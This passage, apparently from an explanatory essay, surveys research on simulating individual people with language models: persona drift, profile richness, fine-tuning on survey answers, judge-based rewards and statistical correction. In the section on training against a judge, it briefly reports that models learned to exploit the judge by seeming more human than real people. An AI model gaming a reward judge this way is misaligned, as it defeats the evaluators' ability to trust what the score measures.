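Some behaviour fits the hypothesis less well. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to a failed attempt to portray a consistent character. That may be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour counts as poor execution. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is.

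Most of this evidence concerns how the Assistant gets its traits, not how well a model imitates a real person. Grief-Albert and colleagues extend the idea by suggesting that a post-trained model may produce the Assistant's impression of a respondent. They also offer a simpler explanation that doesn't involve characters, which is that post-training makes outputs less varied. The direction of the errors can distinguish the two explanations. A general loss of variety would make a simulation repeat its most likely answer, whatever that was, whereas the Assistant's influence should pull it towards the answer the model gives with no persona.

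### When other people's text takes over

The third explanation has less formal evidence, but a blogger's account of a Tumblr bot illustrates it. The blogger trained early versions mainly on their own posts, using GPT-2, a weak model by later standards. They later moved to better models and added more and more of other people's blogs, until their own posts were a tiny share of the training text. The bot made more sense but sounded more like a generic Tumblr user, even when the prompt contained the blogger's username. In the last few versions, the blogger added a final round of training on their own posts alone, and the bot sounded noticeably more like them again.

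The final round used posts that were already in the collection, so their order and weight must have mattered. But the blogger judged the result by how it sounded, and the bot also chose each post from about ten candidates, largely by predicting which would be popular. The account also concerns voice, and doesn't show that the bot's opinions on new subjects moved back towards the blogger's.

Where information appears in a prompt can matter too. Li and colleagues found that removing the first seven interview answers did more damage than replacing the later ones. The question itself may also have an effect. Lu and colleagues could predict much of a model's position on the Assistant Axis from the user's latest message (R² between 0.53 and 0.77). Requests for practical help kept the model near the Assistant, while requests for a particular author's voice moved it away. A tester could therefore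 ask the simulated woman about hospital prices once as a rating task and once as an interview question. The columns are the same both times, so a consistent difference in her view would have to come from the wording.

### Richer profiles

If the record is too thin, the obvious remedy is a fuller one. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* tested this with five invented people. DeepSeek's chat model took a personality test as each person 300 times with a full profile and 300 times with a shortened one. The full profiles gave more consistent results for all five people and made them easier to tell apart. When software sorted the results into groups, the groups' agreement with the true identities was 0.73 for the shortened profiles and 0.98 for the full ones, where 1 is perfect.

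The benefit was very uneven. Most pairs were easy to distinguish even with short profiles, but for one pair agreement rose from 0.08 to 0.92. Those two people became easier to separate mainly because each person's scores varied less from one run to the next, while their average scores moved only a little further apart.

Because the people were invented, nobody could tell whether the steadier personalities were correct. A model that reads more about the essayist could become consistently wrong about her. To check for this, researchers can compare the new answers with her own, then repeat the test with an equally long record from another columnist. If both records make the simulation steadier but only hers makes it more accurate, the gain in accuracy comes from the details about her rather than the length of the record.

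In HugAgent, longer interviews barely improved predictions of how people would change their views, so length alone is a poor guide to how useful the material will be. A tester should first look for material that explains the person's reasons, and add it one piece at a time.

### Training on people instead of assistants

When post-training causes the drift, different training might undo it. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the human side of 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT. Starting from a pretrained model gave better predictions of users' messages than starting from a post-trained one. However, these models imitate users in general, not particular people.

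Sorensen and colleagues further trained pretrained models on data from more than 40 sources, much of it sequences of answers, each from one person. The model learns to predict each answer from the ones before it, and so to adjust to an individual. On World Values Survey respondents, whose data was not used in training, the resulting models were 2.2 to 3.7 points more accurate than the standard post-trained models and 0.1 to 3.2 points more accurate than the pretrained models.

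The new training raised the probability Llama gave to the real answer from about 21% to 24%, but its accuracy barely changed, going from 41.6% to 41.7%. Better probabilities are useful, but a model can produce them without identifying anyone's views more often. Testers should therefore report accuracy or correlation alongside any measure based on probability.

Training directly on survey answers can also raise accuracy in a misleading way. When Ziaei trained a post-trained Llama on 100,000 answers to other questions from the same survey, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the spread of its answers fell from 0.64 to 0.50 overall, and to 0.11 for Nigeria. Giving everyone their country's most common answer would have scored 63.2%, so the model may have improved mainly by learning what is typical. Measuring its accuracy on people who didn't give their country's most common answer would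 test this. *The Chameleon's Limit* also found that training models to follow personas narrowed the simulated population.

Ziaei restored some variety by mixing the trained model's predictions with those of an unaligned model, which raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62. The distribution of answers also came slightly closer to the real one. That would help a simulated crowd, but it need not help any individual. Suppose the original predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with people's answers and the added variation was pure noise. The covariance would stay the same while the standard deviation grew, so the correlation would fall:

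0.40 × 0.51/0.62 ≈ 0.33

A tester who sees variance rise should therefore check that correlation rises with it.

Some extra training neither narrows a model nor weakens its predictions. Binz and colleagues, several of whom had earlier trained Centaur on psychology experiments, found that it improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had never seen. But in the mega-study's twin tests, neither Centaur nor fine-tuning on the participants' survey answers outperformed standard GPT-4.1. Deeper character training made historical personas defend their beliefs more often, but with no living people to compare them with, we can't tell whether that was accurate.

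### Training against a judge

A person could give many reasonable replies to the same message, so training a simulation to reproduce the one they happened to write may be too strict. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, rewarded a model for being hard to distinguish from the person. A judge model read the person's earlier messages and two replies, one real and one simulated. It gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be genuine, to 7, if the simulated one did. The reward was

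(min(s, 5) − 1)/6

A score of 4, meaning the judge couldn't tell, earned a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earned 0.67. The researchers capped the reward there because models in early trials had learned to exploit the judge by seeming more human than real people did.

They trained Qwen3 8B, first on real replies and then with this reward, and tested it on people who weren't in the training data. In chat conversations, human judges picked the simulated reply over the real one 57% of the time, compared with 49% after the first stage alone and 50% for a model rewarded for matching the content of the real reply. On Reddit discussions, judges picked the simulated reply 50% of the time, compared with 41% after the first stage and 52% for the content-matching model, so the new reward had no advantage there over matching content.

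A rate above 50% means people found the imitation more convincing than the person. A caricature could also score above 50%, because someone who has read ten columns about fences may expect the next one to be about fences too.

The training did improve content somewhat. The new model's replies resembled the real ones about as closely as those from the model trained to match the real replies. But replies can seem human without closely resembling the person's own. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only a summary of the person, with no earlier messages, its replies seemed about as human as before but were less similar to the real ones. In one version, chat replies scored 4.26 out of 7 for seeming human and only 4.7% for similarity.

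Similarity scores can also mislead. GPT-5 scored well on Reddit, probably because its long replies covered more of the points the real person had made. A simulated essayist that lists every argument about hospital prices would benefit in the same way. To detect whether training has improved the voice but left the views unchanged, the tester should ask new questions on which the real essayist disagrees with the model's default view, rewrite the answers from before and after training in neutral prose, and compare the positions they take.

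### Correcting the answers with a human sample

Another approach leaves the model as it is and uses some real answers to correct the rest. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested a method called prediction-powered inference. It estimates a population average as

λ × (average of twins without human answers) + average of (human answer − λ × twin's answer)

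The second average covers people who have both a twin and a real answer. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the twins count. For an invented example, suppose 900 twins rate a policy 4.8 on average. Another 100 people rate it 4.1, while their own twins give it 4.9. With λ = 1, the estimate is

4.8 + (4.1 − 4.9) = 4.0

The twins' answers are 0.8 more favourable than the real ones, so the method subtracts 0.8 from the rest of the twins' answers. With λ = 0, it does not use the twins and returns the human average of 4.1.

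This removes a shared lean towards the default, but the twins save human effort only if they also predict who will answer high or low. With n people who answered, N additional twins and a correlation of ρ between people and their twins, the variance of the estimate can fall by at most

ρ²/(1 + n/N)

In the example, a correlation of 0.2 would cut the variance by 3.6%, making the 100 human answers about as precise as 104 would be without the simulation. A correlation of 0.5 would make them about as precise as 129.

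Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments with the GPT-4.1-mini twins that Toubia and colleagues had released. They calculated the correlation between the twins and their human counterparts within each experimental condition, so that reproducing the average effect could not raise it. The median was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a choice affects what people choose, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for the humans. But the correlation was 0.003, so the twins barely predicted which people would differ from the average.

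The researchers then asked whether twins could make up for a study that was 10% short of participants. Doing so requires a correlation of at least √0.1, or about 0.32. The highest correlation in the 12 experiments was 0.26, and the twins never made up the shortfall in 500 simulated attempts per experiment.

Newer models improved more at reproducing averages than at simulating individuals. The researchers tested this with a study of how much Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, because a person's party should be informative there. The real overestimates ranged from about 24 to 38 points.

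| Earlier and later model | Average error in the overestimates | Correlation with individuals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-5.4 | 44.8 → 23.3 | 0.190 → 0.222 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 → 69.4 | 0.017 → 0.111 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 → 15.8 | 0.195 → 0.187 |

GPT-5.4 had half the error of GPT-4.1-mini but captured hardly any more about individuals. Richer profiles didn't reliably help either. In simulations of a second group of people, Qwen3.8's error was 20.5 points when it was given nine basic facts about each person and 29.2 when it was given a summary of a much fuller record. For GPT-5.4, the summary worked slightly better than the facts.

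Correction with 500 human answers reduced the error to 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.5 for GPT-4.1-mini, even though the older model had started with a much larger error. But those 500 people were almost half of the original human sample, and their answers alone would have given a good estimate. The second group had never answered these questions, so the researchers could only compare its corrected results with those of the original sample.

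Comparing the corrected estimate with one based on the human answers alone can reveal a false success. If the corrected estimate is no more precise, the twins have contributed nothing. In this study, a practical version of the method, which had to learn λ from a limited sample, was often less precise than the human answers alone. A correction may also stop working when the model or the wording changes. Zhou and colleagues tested six pairs of models and found that, after rewording, relearning how training had changed persona effects predicted new answers better than reusing the old pattern in every pair.

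For a single person, the same method can correct an overall bias in the ratings but not a misunderstanding of the person's views. Suppose a simulation of the essayist rates 20 proposed rules one point higher on average than she would. Subtracting a point from each rating fixes the average. But if she would give a 6 to requiring hospitals to publish prices and a 2 to licensing dog groomers, and the simulation gives both a 5, the correction changes both to a 4, which still leaves out her preference for the first.
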